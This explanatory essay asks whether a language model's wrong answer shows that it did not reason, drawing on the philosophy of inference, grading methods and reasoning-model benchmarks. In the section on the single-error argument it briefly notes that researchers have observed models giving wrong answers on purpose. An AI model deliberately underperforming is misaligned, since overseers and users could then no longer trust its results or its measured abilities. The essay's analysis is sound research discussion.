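# Does a wrong answer show that a language model did not reason?

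## The question and how language models produce answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next, and it learned to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. They make mistakes, sometimes on questions a child could answer, and people often quickly conclude that the model was not reasoning. They assume, roughly, that a system that had worked out the answer would have got it right, so the error points to a simpler process, such as imitating similar-looking text.

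Some researchers also infer from wrong answers that language models don't reason, though they argue more carefully. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that a team at Apple called the models' reasoning an "Illusion of Thinking" in 2025 because their accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the result as the effect of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The popular reply to the inference is more general. People make mistakes too, and nobody decides that a pupil can't think because the pupil got a multiplication wrong. Examiners even give marks for sound working that ends in the wrong number. But this reply assumes that a model's written working is related to its answer in the same way as a pupil's, which is an open question.

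By late 2026, both sides had examples to cite. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered Anthropic's model Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified it a day later. Earlier in the same six months, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician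 just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI's models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and produced 706 further results in a single release. Four days after the Riemann announcement, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity’s First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their error rates don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because a seed question was included only if at least one of five trial models had failed it at least once in four tries. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where the models may have misread the picture rather than reasoned badly about it.

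### Three readings of one inference

Someone who says "It got this wrong, so it was not reasoning" may mean that the error proves the model did not reason, may be offering the error as evidence, or may be summarizing many errors. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the others.

A wrong answer proves that a language model did not reason only if anything that reasons about a question answers it correctly. That premise is false, because people who work carefully through a long multiplication sometimes forget to carry a digit. Defining "reasoning" as a process that never goes wrong would save the proof, but it would also mean that no human reasons, so the proof would no longer show anything specific to language models.

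A wrong answer can be evidence that a system did not reason, but it is not proof. It is evidence whenever systems that do not reason would get the question wrong more often than systems that do, and it is stronger when the ratio between the two error rates is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that reasoners miss a certain easy question 2% of the time and non-reasoners miss it 90% of the time. A miss is then 45 times as likely from a non-reasoner, which makes it strong evidence. If reasoners miss a hard question 60% of the time and non-reasoners 90%, a miss is only 1.5 times as likely from a non-reasoner, so it is weak evidence. A wrong answer can even be evidence that a system did reason. Some questions are so common that a system could answer them by retrieval, which means recalling the answer or a close match instead of deriving it, and a system that derives the answer risks mistakes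 that retrieval avoids. Errors on easy questions are therefore especially strong evidence against reasoning only when the system could not simply have memorised the answers.

The remaining version concerns many answers. Two systems may each score 90% on a test, with one getting some of the longest calculations wrong and the other failing every problem that mentions an irrelevant number. The second system's errors suggest that it responds to surface features of the question. The Apple team's claim is of this kind because it concerns a collapse in accuracy rather than any one wrong answer.

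Whichever version they have in mind, people tend to move from concluding that a model "did not reason this time" to concluding that it "cannot reason". A single answer will rarely support that much larger claim.

### How a model generates text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary that includes common words, fragments of rarer words, digits or short groups of digits, and punctuation marks. At each step, the model's neural network (in effect a very large formula whose numerical settings come from training) takes in all the tokens so far and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end.

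Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a model small enough to make the whole procedure visible. It handles only the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". Each "sentence" gives the starting board in 16 tokens and then names the tile that moves at each step. Bhatia trained the model on a million such sentences from a solving algorithm, then had it continue from 3,000 boards it had not seen. It solved 2,998 of them, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. Nobody gave the model the rules. It only predicts the next token, but because the training sentences record solutions, predicting well means choosing good moves.

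Then Bhatia tried a board one move away from the solution. The model failed, and it failed again on a board that was already solved, with a probability above 97% on its first wrong moves. The explanation lies in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting boards most likely include none. Anyone who saw just the one-move failure would conclude that the model can't play at all; anyone who saw just the 3,000 scrambled boards would conclude that it had learned the puzzle in general. Both would be wrong, and it takes accuracy across the whole range of difficulty to find out what the model did learn. (This is a tiny model with one task. It illustrates a mechanism, and it can't tell anyone how many errors of commercial systems have the same cause.)

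Bhatia's program always took the most probable token. Chat products usually pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. Kelly and colleagues measured this inconsistency by running each prompt repeatedly and grouping the prompts into families of four close variants. The five best models all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and variants. A single wrong answer is therefore one sample from the answers a model might give, and on these questions the same model also answered the same prompt or a close variant correctly.

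### A problem about pens, and what a trace is

Take a word problem from primary school. A shop buys 17 boxes of 24 pens and sells 139 pens. How many are left? The shop started with 17 × 24 = 408 pens, and 408 − 139 = 269. Imagine four replies from language models:

- Answer A writes 17 × 24 = 398, then 398 − 139 = 259.
- Answer B writes 17 × 24 = 418, then 418 − 139 = 269.
- Answer C writes 24 + 17 = 41, then 139 − 41 = 98.
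- Answer D writes only "259".

A reply's final answer is the number it gives as its solution. The intermediate steps before that number are the reply's trace, which researchers also call a "chain of thought". Answer D has no trace.

When a model writes down its steps, it can use their results later. Once Answer A contains "398", the network takes in that number for every later token, and its prediction after "398 − 139 =" depends on it. This splits a long calculation into several short ones, each with its inputs already in the text. Later steps also build on an early error, which is how Answer A arrives at 259. In Answer D, any multiplication had to happen inside the network before it produced "259".

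Quanta Magazine dates the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models gave better answers to simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just a request to "think step by step". Late in 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering, without the user having to ask. The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make whatever led to success more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so Answer B would get the full reward and Answer A nothing. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who often criticises claims about AI, told Quanta that reasoning models are more accurate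 on reasoning tasks than plain language models.

Strictly speaking, the trace is more output, not a transcript of the model's thinking. For each token, a large network carries out billions of multiplications and additions on long lists of numbers, and none of that arithmetic appears in the text. The line "17 × 24 = 398" is evidence that the network gave those tokens a fair probability, but not of why it did. Perhaps the network in effect added 17 × 20 = 340 to an incorrect 17 × 4 = 58. Perhaps it only produced a number of about the right size that ends in 8, as the product of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 4 must. Researchers dispute how closely traces match the process behind the answer, and the public often can't inspect the raw traces. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold those of their reasoning models, so the "thinking" on a user's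 screen may be an edited version.

### Grading the final answer and grading the steps

Final-answer grading compares the final answer with a key and ignores everything before it. Much of its appeal for anyone testing many models on many questions is that a program can do it almost instantly and two graders will rarely disagree. On the pen problem, only Answer B passes, even though both of its lines are wrong. Its product is ten too high and its subtraction is ten too low (418 − 139 is 279), so the errors cancel. Answer A, which contains one error, gets a zero, as do Answers C and D.

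Step grading scores the individual steps of a trace or proof, whatever the final answer. It separates the replies quite differently:

| Answer | Final answer | Final-answer grading | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 259 | Fail | Wrong product | Correct subtraction from 398 |
| B | 269 | Pass | Wrong product | Wrong subtraction |
| C | 98 | Fail | True sum, but the problem calls for a product | True subtraction, but of the wrong quantities |
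| D | 259 | Fail | None | None |

Both equations in Answer C are true, so a grader who checks only the arithmetic gives it full marks and ranks it above Answer A. But it makes no sense to add the number of boxes to the number of pens in each box, so a grader who asks whether each step helps to solve the problem gives Answer C no marks. Anyone who grades steps has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct step, and the ranking of A and C depends on that decision.

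Real output can also mix correct and incorrect steps. In *This is DEFINITELY worth $2 trillion*, Berenson describes a geometry problem that his ninth-grade daughter gave to Claude. She needed to find x and y from a figure showing three angles of 3x + 15, 4x − 5 and 5y degrees. Claude correctly set the first two angles equal and got x = 20, which makes each of them 75 degrees. It then took the third angle to be 105 degrees when it was also 75, and so gave y = 21 instead of 15. It repeated 21 when the girl objected, and changed its answer only after she pointed out the angle's position in the figure. A grader who checked only the final answer would fail the reply, while one who checked each step would find sound algebra throughout and one misread angle. One family's anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a wrong final answer can follow mostly correct work.

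Formal proof is the strictest form of step grading. Understanding AI notes that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so the conclusion of Alpöge's proof surprised nobody. All the value lay in the steps, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. No comparably rigorous checker exists for a trace in ordinary prose. A Lean check also covers only the Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its accompanying Lean code and found that they do not correspond, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

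Answer D gives only the number 259, with no steps to check. The network may have internally done the same faulty multiplication as in Answer A, or it may have guessed a plausible number. Final-answer grading gives A and D the same mark, and step grading can't be applied to D.

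## What counts as reasoning, and how it can go wrong

Most people would say that Answer D came from bad reasoning if the network multiplied and got the product wrong, and from no reasoning if it guessed. To tell these cases apart, we need an account of reasoning that doesn't depend on getting the right answer. Philosophers have offered several, mostly with people rather than machines in mind. They disagree about a lot, but on all the accounts below, someone can reason and still be wrong.

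### What philosophers mean by reasoning

Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that reasoning is different from logic. Logic concerns what follows from what. Modus ponens, for example, is the principle that "q" follows from "p" together with "if p then q", and it has no exceptions. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it has no exceptionless rule of that kind. Suppose a man believes that the library is open and that its lights are on whenever it is open, but he arrives to find the windows dark. His two beliefs still imply that the lights are on, but he should give up one of them instead of accepting what they imply. Harman also pointed out that a finite mind would waste memory by storing every trivial consequence of its beliefs. Someone who can't see what is wrong with a paradox, he added, may do best to tolerate the contradiction for a while, so a person can hold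 inconsistent beliefs without reasoning badly.

One belief can also cause another without any reasoning. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks about how much fun he is having, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought directly and reliably causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. By contrast, someone who remembers on waking that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet does make an inference. Boghossian's explanation is that this person takes the rain to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of that. He calls this the Taking Condition and holds that nothing counts as inference without it.

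Boghossian adapted the condition from the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something because one is "cognisant" of other truths that justify it. Frege's wording would make bad reasoning impossible, because nobody can be cognisant of a justification that doesn't exist. "Takes" allows for bad reasoning, because people can take premises to support a conclusion they don't actually support. The condition also excludes some transitions to true conclusions. Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. But if someone claims to infer it from those axioms in a single step, Boghossian doubts that this is an inference, since no ordinary person can see the support without the proof.

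"Taking" is harder to explain. If it is the further belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief may become one more premise, and the thinker then needs another belief to connect the enlarged set to the conclusion. In Lewis Carroll's story of this regress, a tortoise accepts every premise and logical principle that Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion. Boghossian once thought the problem could not be solved, but in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) he suggests that taking can start from an intuition and then guide thought tacitly, as a practised phone user still follows the steps for unlocking the phone without thinking about them.

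A rule can also connect premises and conclusion. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome gives the example of someone who believes that mammals don't lay eggs and then sees a platypus laying one. The person thinks that if platypuses lay eggs they are not mammals, and concludes that they are not mammals. On Broome's account, this is reasoning if the person is conscious of the contents of these beliefs and derives the conclusion from them by applying a rule, in this case modus ponens. The person doesn't have to be able to state the rule, just as most people can't state the rules of grammar they follow. The rule doesn't have to be a good one either. Broome would still count it as reasoning, though incorrect, if someone thought "If it rained, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it rained," even though a burst pipe or a street cleaner could have wet the streets.

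Grice (2001), in *Aspects of Reason*, a book of lectures from the late 1970s, also counts bad reasoning as reasoning, even some that he considered appalling. On his account, a reasoner intends the conclusion to be one that would follow validly once someone filled in the unstated premises, and people can intend that and fail. Nes notes in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference* that Grice, Boghossian and Broome differ on what thought connects premises to conclusion. Grice takes it to be that the premises are good reasons for the conclusion, Boghossian that they support it, and Broome that they imply it. A thinker can be mistaken about any of these.

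### A verb of doing or a verb of succeeding

People find it natural to infer from an error that there was no reasoning, even though reasoning plainly allows for error. Part of the explanation may be grammatical. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle distinguished verbs for doing an activity from verbs for succeeding at it. A doctor can treat a patient without healing them, just as someone can look for a key without finding it.

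Someone can reason badly and still be reasoning, just as a doctor can treat a patient without healing them. "Prove" and "work out", like "heal", imply success. Someone who tries to work out 17 × 24 and gets 398 has not worked out the product, which is 408, but may still have reasoned about it. Likewise, a model's wrong answer shows that it did not work out the answer, but doesn't show that it did no reasoning.

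Someone could still define "reasoning" so that it requires success. An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. On a strict success definition, a system reasons only when it reaches its conclusion by a sound argument. Every wrong answer then shows that the system didn't reason, but only because the definition guarantees it. The definition also has a strange result for people. If two detectives go through identical steps but a witness has lied to one of them, it implies that only the other was reasoning, though neither could have noticed any difference. A milder definition would require only a valid argument. It would count both detectives as reasoning if their steps were valid, but it would still exclude anyone who forgot to carry a digit when adding.

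On a process definition, whether a system reasoned depends on how it got from the question to the answer. A workable version, close to Broome's but without his condition about consciousness, is that a system reasons to an answer when it derives the answer from other contents by applying a rule, good or bad, about what supports what. A system can therefore reason and still get the answer wrong, because it had false premises, used a bad rule, or misapplied a good one. It didn't reason if it got the answer without such a derivation.

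A nurse who asks a model for a drug dose needs the right number, and would get little comfort from learning that the model reached the wrong one by a reasonable process. The words "accurate" and "reliable" already describe what the nurse needs. If "reasoning" meant the same thing, it would be useless for asking why a system got an answer wrong.

### Other ways to produce an answer

Retrieval is the most familiar alternative to reasoning. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everybody else's. Perhaps the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. If the question changed from 17 boxes of pens to 18, such a student might still give the answer for 17. But retrieval is an alternative to reasoning only when the system recalls the answer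 to the whole question. Pupils doing long multiplication recall that 7 × 4 is 28, but they are still reasoning, because they have to combine that with other products to get a result.

Guessing is harder to define, because a guess and a calculation can produce the same wrong number. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, takes an example from Wittgenstein in which a pupil answers "1004" to "1000 + 2?". The pupil may think that addition stops at 1000 and that any number will do as an answer, or may be following a rule with an odd idea of what adding 2 means past 1000. Checking makes sense only to the pupil who is following a rule, because that pupil thinks that there is a right answer and that checking might turn up a different one.

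Broome adds that the right answer by the pupil's own rule is the one that would come up frequently if the pupil did the sum several times. If no answer would, there is no standard and the pupil is not following a rule. It is easy to run a language model many times, but repeated answers don't always show that it is following a rule. If the software always takes the most probable token, as it did in Bhatia's sliding-tile program, the model will repeat its answer even if it is only a guess. Agreement between runs is more informative when the software picks tokens at random, but even then the model might simply be biased towards one number.

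Imitation of form means producing text that looks like an argument, when whether a line follows logically has no effect on whether it gets written. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, discuss one such mechanism that researchers have found in language models, the induction head, which continues a text by repeating whatever followed the same words earlier. It would complete "All cats are animals. Therefore, all cats are" with "animals", which is a valid inference, and "Some cats are black. Therefore, all cats are" with "black", which is not. Chan and colleagues argue that valid and invalid conclusions can both be by-products of such patterns.

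Anyone can test this example, whereas people often call a model's work "mere imitation" without saying what would change their minds. Gilestro objects in *The Mimicry Trap* that the charge then can't be proven wrong, since its defenders can reclassify any performance, however good, as better imitation. That is a fair complaint about some critics of language models, but it doesn't apply to the claim about induction heads, which includes a prediction of where the imitation will fail.

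The philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme alternative to reasoning, a giant lookup table with a sensible stored reply to every possible conversation. As Gilestro recounts it, the machine would pass any test of conversation just by finding the right entry. If a system can give good answers without reasoning, right answers don't prove that it reasoned, just as wrong answers don't prove that it didn't. Gilestro replies that the table would be larger than the observable universe, and that language models can't be lookup tables because they are much smaller than the text they learned from.

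This reply works for conversation in general but not for every test. If the pen problem always has two-digit numbers of boxes and of pens per box and a three-digit number of sales, it has at most 90 × 90 × 900 = 7.29 million versions, and an ordinary phone could store all the answers. It could not store the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers, because there are more than 10³⁹ pairs. Even a model too small to store every answer may store the common ones. How far Gilestro's point rules out retrieval therefore depends on how many questions the test could have asked and how many of them the model is likely to have seen.

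### The argument from a single error

The popular argument, set out in full, is short:

1. If a system reasons its way to an answer, the answer is right.
2. This answer is wrong.
3. So the system did not reason its way to this answer.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise. The second premise is usually true, although answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. The first premise is false for several independent reasons.

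Broome's platypus observer is one counterexample. The observer's steps are valid, but the conclusion is false because some mammals do lay eggs. The observer went wrong before the reasoning began. Similarly, in the geometry problem that Berenson's daughter gave it, Claude misread an angle as 105 degrees, then correctly derived y = 21 from 5y = 105. Wright (2012) points out that people may also deliberately infer from a proposition they take to be false, for instance to look for consequences that show it is false.

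A well-reasoned conclusion can also turn out false. Someone who holds one of a hundred raffle tickets reasonably concludes that it will lose. If it wins, the conclusion was false, but the reasoning was fine. Boghossian remarks that a mathematician should be troubled to hear that an inference was strong but not deductively valid, whereas a scientist need not be. Even when every step is valid, uncertainty in the premises adds up. If ten independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, a conclusion that requires all ten has only about a 35% chance. Harman concluded more generally that rational people who know they are fallible should believe that at least one of their beliefs is false. If the popular argument's first premise were true, none of them could have reached a false belief by reasoning.

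Reasoning can also go wrong through arithmetic slips. Broome describes someone who adds up a long column of numbers, suspects a mistake, and does the sum again. Suppose a pupil multiplies 17 by 24 four times and gets 408, 408, 398 and 408. The 398 is wrong by the pupil's own rule. But the pupil used the same method each time and slipped on a single digit, so it would be very strange to say that the pupil reasoned on only three of the four occasions.

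The first premise becomes true if we add the conditions it leaves out. If a system reasons to an answer from true premises, uses only valid rules and applies them without a slip, then its answer is right. But this makes the argument much weaker, because a wrong answer then shows only that at least one of those conditions failed. The system may not have reasoned, or it may have reasoned from a false premise, used an invalid rule or misapplied a valid one.

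All of this assumes that the system was trying to answer correctly. Chan and colleagues doubt this for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of why they are wrong, so a base model that continues a multiple-choice question in that style may do the same and still be predicting the text well. Chan and colleagues compare testing base models for correct reasoning with testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell patients' gender. They think the objection no longer applies once developers train a model to follow users' instructions, because answering correctly is then part of its task. Researchers have also observed models giving wrong answers on purpose, and reasoning may have produced those errors.

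### How badly a reasoner can reason

A definition of reasoning as a process that can follow bad rules needs some limit, because with enough ingenuity an observer can find a rule that fits any output. If a system answers "Tuesday" to the pen problem and "blue" to the next question, an observer could invent a principle that produces both answers, but it would be pointless to call the system a poor reasoner.

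Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that there is a limit to how mistaken a creature can be and still have beliefs. To say what a creature believes, an interpreter has to make sense of what it says and does, and can only do that by finding it largely consistent and largely right about ordinary things. Past a certain point, more mistakes are evidence that the creature has no beliefs rather than strange ones. Grzankowski and colleagues mention a view of this kind, on which having a mind is being interpretable against a background of rationality and truth.

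Christopher Cherniak set the threshold lower in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). An ideally rational agent would draw every appropriate conclusion from its beliefs, which no finite creature could do. But if an agent drew none of these conclusions, there would be no point in crediting it with the beliefs. Cherniak therefore requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires.

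Boghossian preferred not to assume such limits, and he noted that they would leave plenty of room for bad reasoning anyway. Davidson's and Cherniak's limits show how a large collection of errors could count against reasoning altogether. The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas made this kind of case against OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. But a single wrong answer doesn't show that an agent falls outside these limits, because an agent can satisfy "some, though not necessarily all" and still get that question wrong.

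Cherniak's condition also suggests that reasoning comes in degrees, since a system can fall anywhere between making some inferences and making all of them. One system might apply a rule to any subject matter, and another only to familiar examples. What counts as a single step varies too. Boghossian allows that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found facts about numbers obvious that others could not see, might have been able to infer directly what the rest of us would need a proof for. Bhatia's puzzle program, which solved almost every scrambled board but failed one move from the solution, shows how uneven an ability can be within one task. It is more useful to ask which boards that program can solve than whether it can solve the puzzle. Similarly, it is usually better to ask whether a model can reason about a particular subject, and how far that ability extends, than whether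 it can reason in general.

### Could a language model meet these conditions?

Language model researchers often define reasoning loosely. Chan and colleagues call it the process of drawing conclusions from existing information, and leave open whether models do it in any deeper sense. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) criticizes the field for having no clear meaning for the word. One survey that Højer quotes describes reasoning as logical and systematic thinking, but also includes an informal kind based on intuition and experience. According to Højer, researchers in practice apply the label to a format of output.

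Højer also argues that language models don't reason. A model with a fixed limit on its input assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far. Mathematicians call a mapping of this kind a Markov kernel, and Højer writes κ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to continuation y after text x. Suppose y follows from x by a logical rule such as modus ponens. Højer's standard for respecting the rule is that

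κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for every such pair, where δ is a small number, and that this continues to hold when someone rewords x without changing its logic. A separate quantity, ε, limits how much the model's predictions may change under such rewording. Training rewards models for matching the statistics of text, and nothing in it forces δ or ε down to zero. Højer concludes that models perform statistical inference and that "reasoning" is the wrong word.

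This doesn't follow. A program that applied modus ponens perfectly would also be a Markov kernel, with δ equal to zero, so being a kernel can't exclude reasoning. Lacking a guarantee is also different from lacking the ability. People have no guarantee either. Højer takes the idea of invariance from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments famously showed that rewording options changes people's choices. δ and ε are still useful because they replace the question "does it reason?" with measurements of how closely a model follows a given rule and how much rewording affects its answers.

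The Taking Condition is more demanding. Boghossian explicitly excludes machines, animals and the automatic processing in the human visual system. He is interested in inference that a thinker does and is responsible for, and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we may hold their designers or users responsible. He also quotes Philip Pettit, who thinks robots can't reason because a robot can't ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what it believes.

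Pettit wrote this in 2007. A reasoning model can now write "does that follow?" in its trace and change course a few lines later, which looks a lot like what Pettit thought robots couldn't do. It still isn't enough for Boghossian. He rejects the suggestion that a person's reasons are whatever the person would cite if asked, because a consideration is someone's reason only if it actually led to the conclusion, and citing it is only evidence that it did. Likewise, a trace full of "so" and "therefore" is only evidence that the model took one line to support the next. To meet Boghossian's condition, something in the network would have to register the support and bring about the conclusion because of it. Boghossian accepts tacit states in people, including children, so we can't rule out such a state in a model just because it isn't visible in the text.

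A model may also lack beliefs to reason with. Grzankowski and colleagues defend ascribing beliefs to models when doing so makes no heavy metaphysical demands, but they urge more caution about consciousness. Broome's condition that the thinker be conscious of the contents might then exclude models, but he was describing only conscious reasoning and allowed that unconscious reasoning may exist. If Wright is correct that one can infer from a mere supposition, reasoning may not require full belief either.

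Some philosophers require much less for reasoning than Boghossian does. Hilary Kornblith, whose view Boghossian discusses, contrasts a frog that keeps snapping at metal pellets with the piping plover. This bird fakes a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but it stops doing so for animals it has learned are harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because its internal states interact on the basis of what they represent. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact this way, though he grants that Kornblith's description may fit what people loosely call inference in machines.

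So a model could reason in Kornblith's sense, and could perhaps meet the functional part of the Taking Condition, depending on what goes on inside it. It can't meet Boghossian's full standard as long as nobody holds machines responsible for how they think. But that standard doesn't support the argument from error, because a machine that never made a mistake would also fail it.

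## Telling a failed performance from a missing ability

Suppose a model answers 398 when asked for 17 × 24, which is 408. It may have a sound method of multiplication but have got one digit wrong while using it, or it may have no method for numbers of that size. The answer looks the same either way. Linguists and psychologists faced this problem with people long before it arose with machines. They say that a system with the method has the competence to multiply and that its error is a slip, meaning that only its performance failed.

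### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion, when they may be tired, distracted or short of memory. For example, "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people can't follow it at first because it overloads their working memory. They do know the grammar, because with a pencil and enough time they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse escaped.

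In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen brought the distinction into a dispute about human irrationality. Psychologists had been collecting simple problems that most people get wrong. In one by Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, but most people pick E and 4, or just E. Cohen argued that results like this can't show that people lack the competence to reason. He thought that standards of good reasoning rest on what ordinary people find compelling on reflection, so people can't turn out to be incompetent by those standards. He concluded that their errors must come from something else, such as the conditions of the test. The obvious problem is that, if this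 argument works, no experiment could show that people lack the competence, however badly they did.

Critics of language models have also used the distinction between performance and competence. Millière (2024) describes, in *Language Models as Models of Language*, a common assumption that the models merely capture patterns of usage, which would be performance without competence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should also apply the distinction when machines fail. If a machine does worse than people on a test, the test conditions may explain the difference. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give an example in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models none. When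 Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which is loaded when applied to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models almost always look for successes that don't reflect competence, and rarely for failures that hide it.

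### Three ways to fail despite having the ability

An auxiliary factor, such as panic, is something outside the competence being tested that can cause a failure. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds that affect language models.

A model can fail a test because the test demands an ability besides the one being measured. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested in two ways whether six models could tell good English from bad. They asked each model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and they also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Comparing probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking. To answer the question, a model has to track grammar and also report on it, and it can fail at the reporting alone. Hu and Levy conclude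 that a wrong answer to such a question isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammar. Reporting is an extra demand only if the test is meant to measure grammar alone, and someone who wants a model to correct a student's essay needs it to report on grammar too.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the user likes before it produces a word, without writing any steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it handled a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but has to buy larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its scores on whole sets of reasoning problems also rose with more rounds, which is stronger evidence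 than a single switch that could be luck. Since the network and the questions stayed the same, the model's early failures came at least partly from too little computation.

Finally, one mechanism in a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network first memorises the sums in its training data and later forms a general method. For a while it has both, and the memorised answers cause errors on new sums until further training removes the memorisation. During that period, its test score understates what it has learned. Nanda and colleagues could tell because they had worked out how the network did its sums, but someone who saw only the score might have concluded that it had no general method.

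Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented extensively with OpenAI's GPT-3, said in 2020 that sampling can show that a model has some knowledge but can't show that it lacks it, because a different prompt might have brought the knowledge out. This is a good warning against relying on any single prompt. But a right answer may come from a guess or from retrieval, so it doesn't always show that the model has an ability. And if a model keeps failing after people have tried hard to remove every other possible cause of failure, that is evidence, though never proof, that the ability is absent.

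### The collapse in "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested competitors' reasoning models on four puzzles. They used puzzles because models may have seen the questions from familiar maths tests in training. They could also change the size of each puzzle while keeping its rules fixed, and check every move with a simulator.

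In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles are Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

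The researchers ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle and mostly allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models built on the same base, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On larger ones, the accuracy of both fell to roughly zero. The reasoning models' traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but got shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

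Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They suggest that River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

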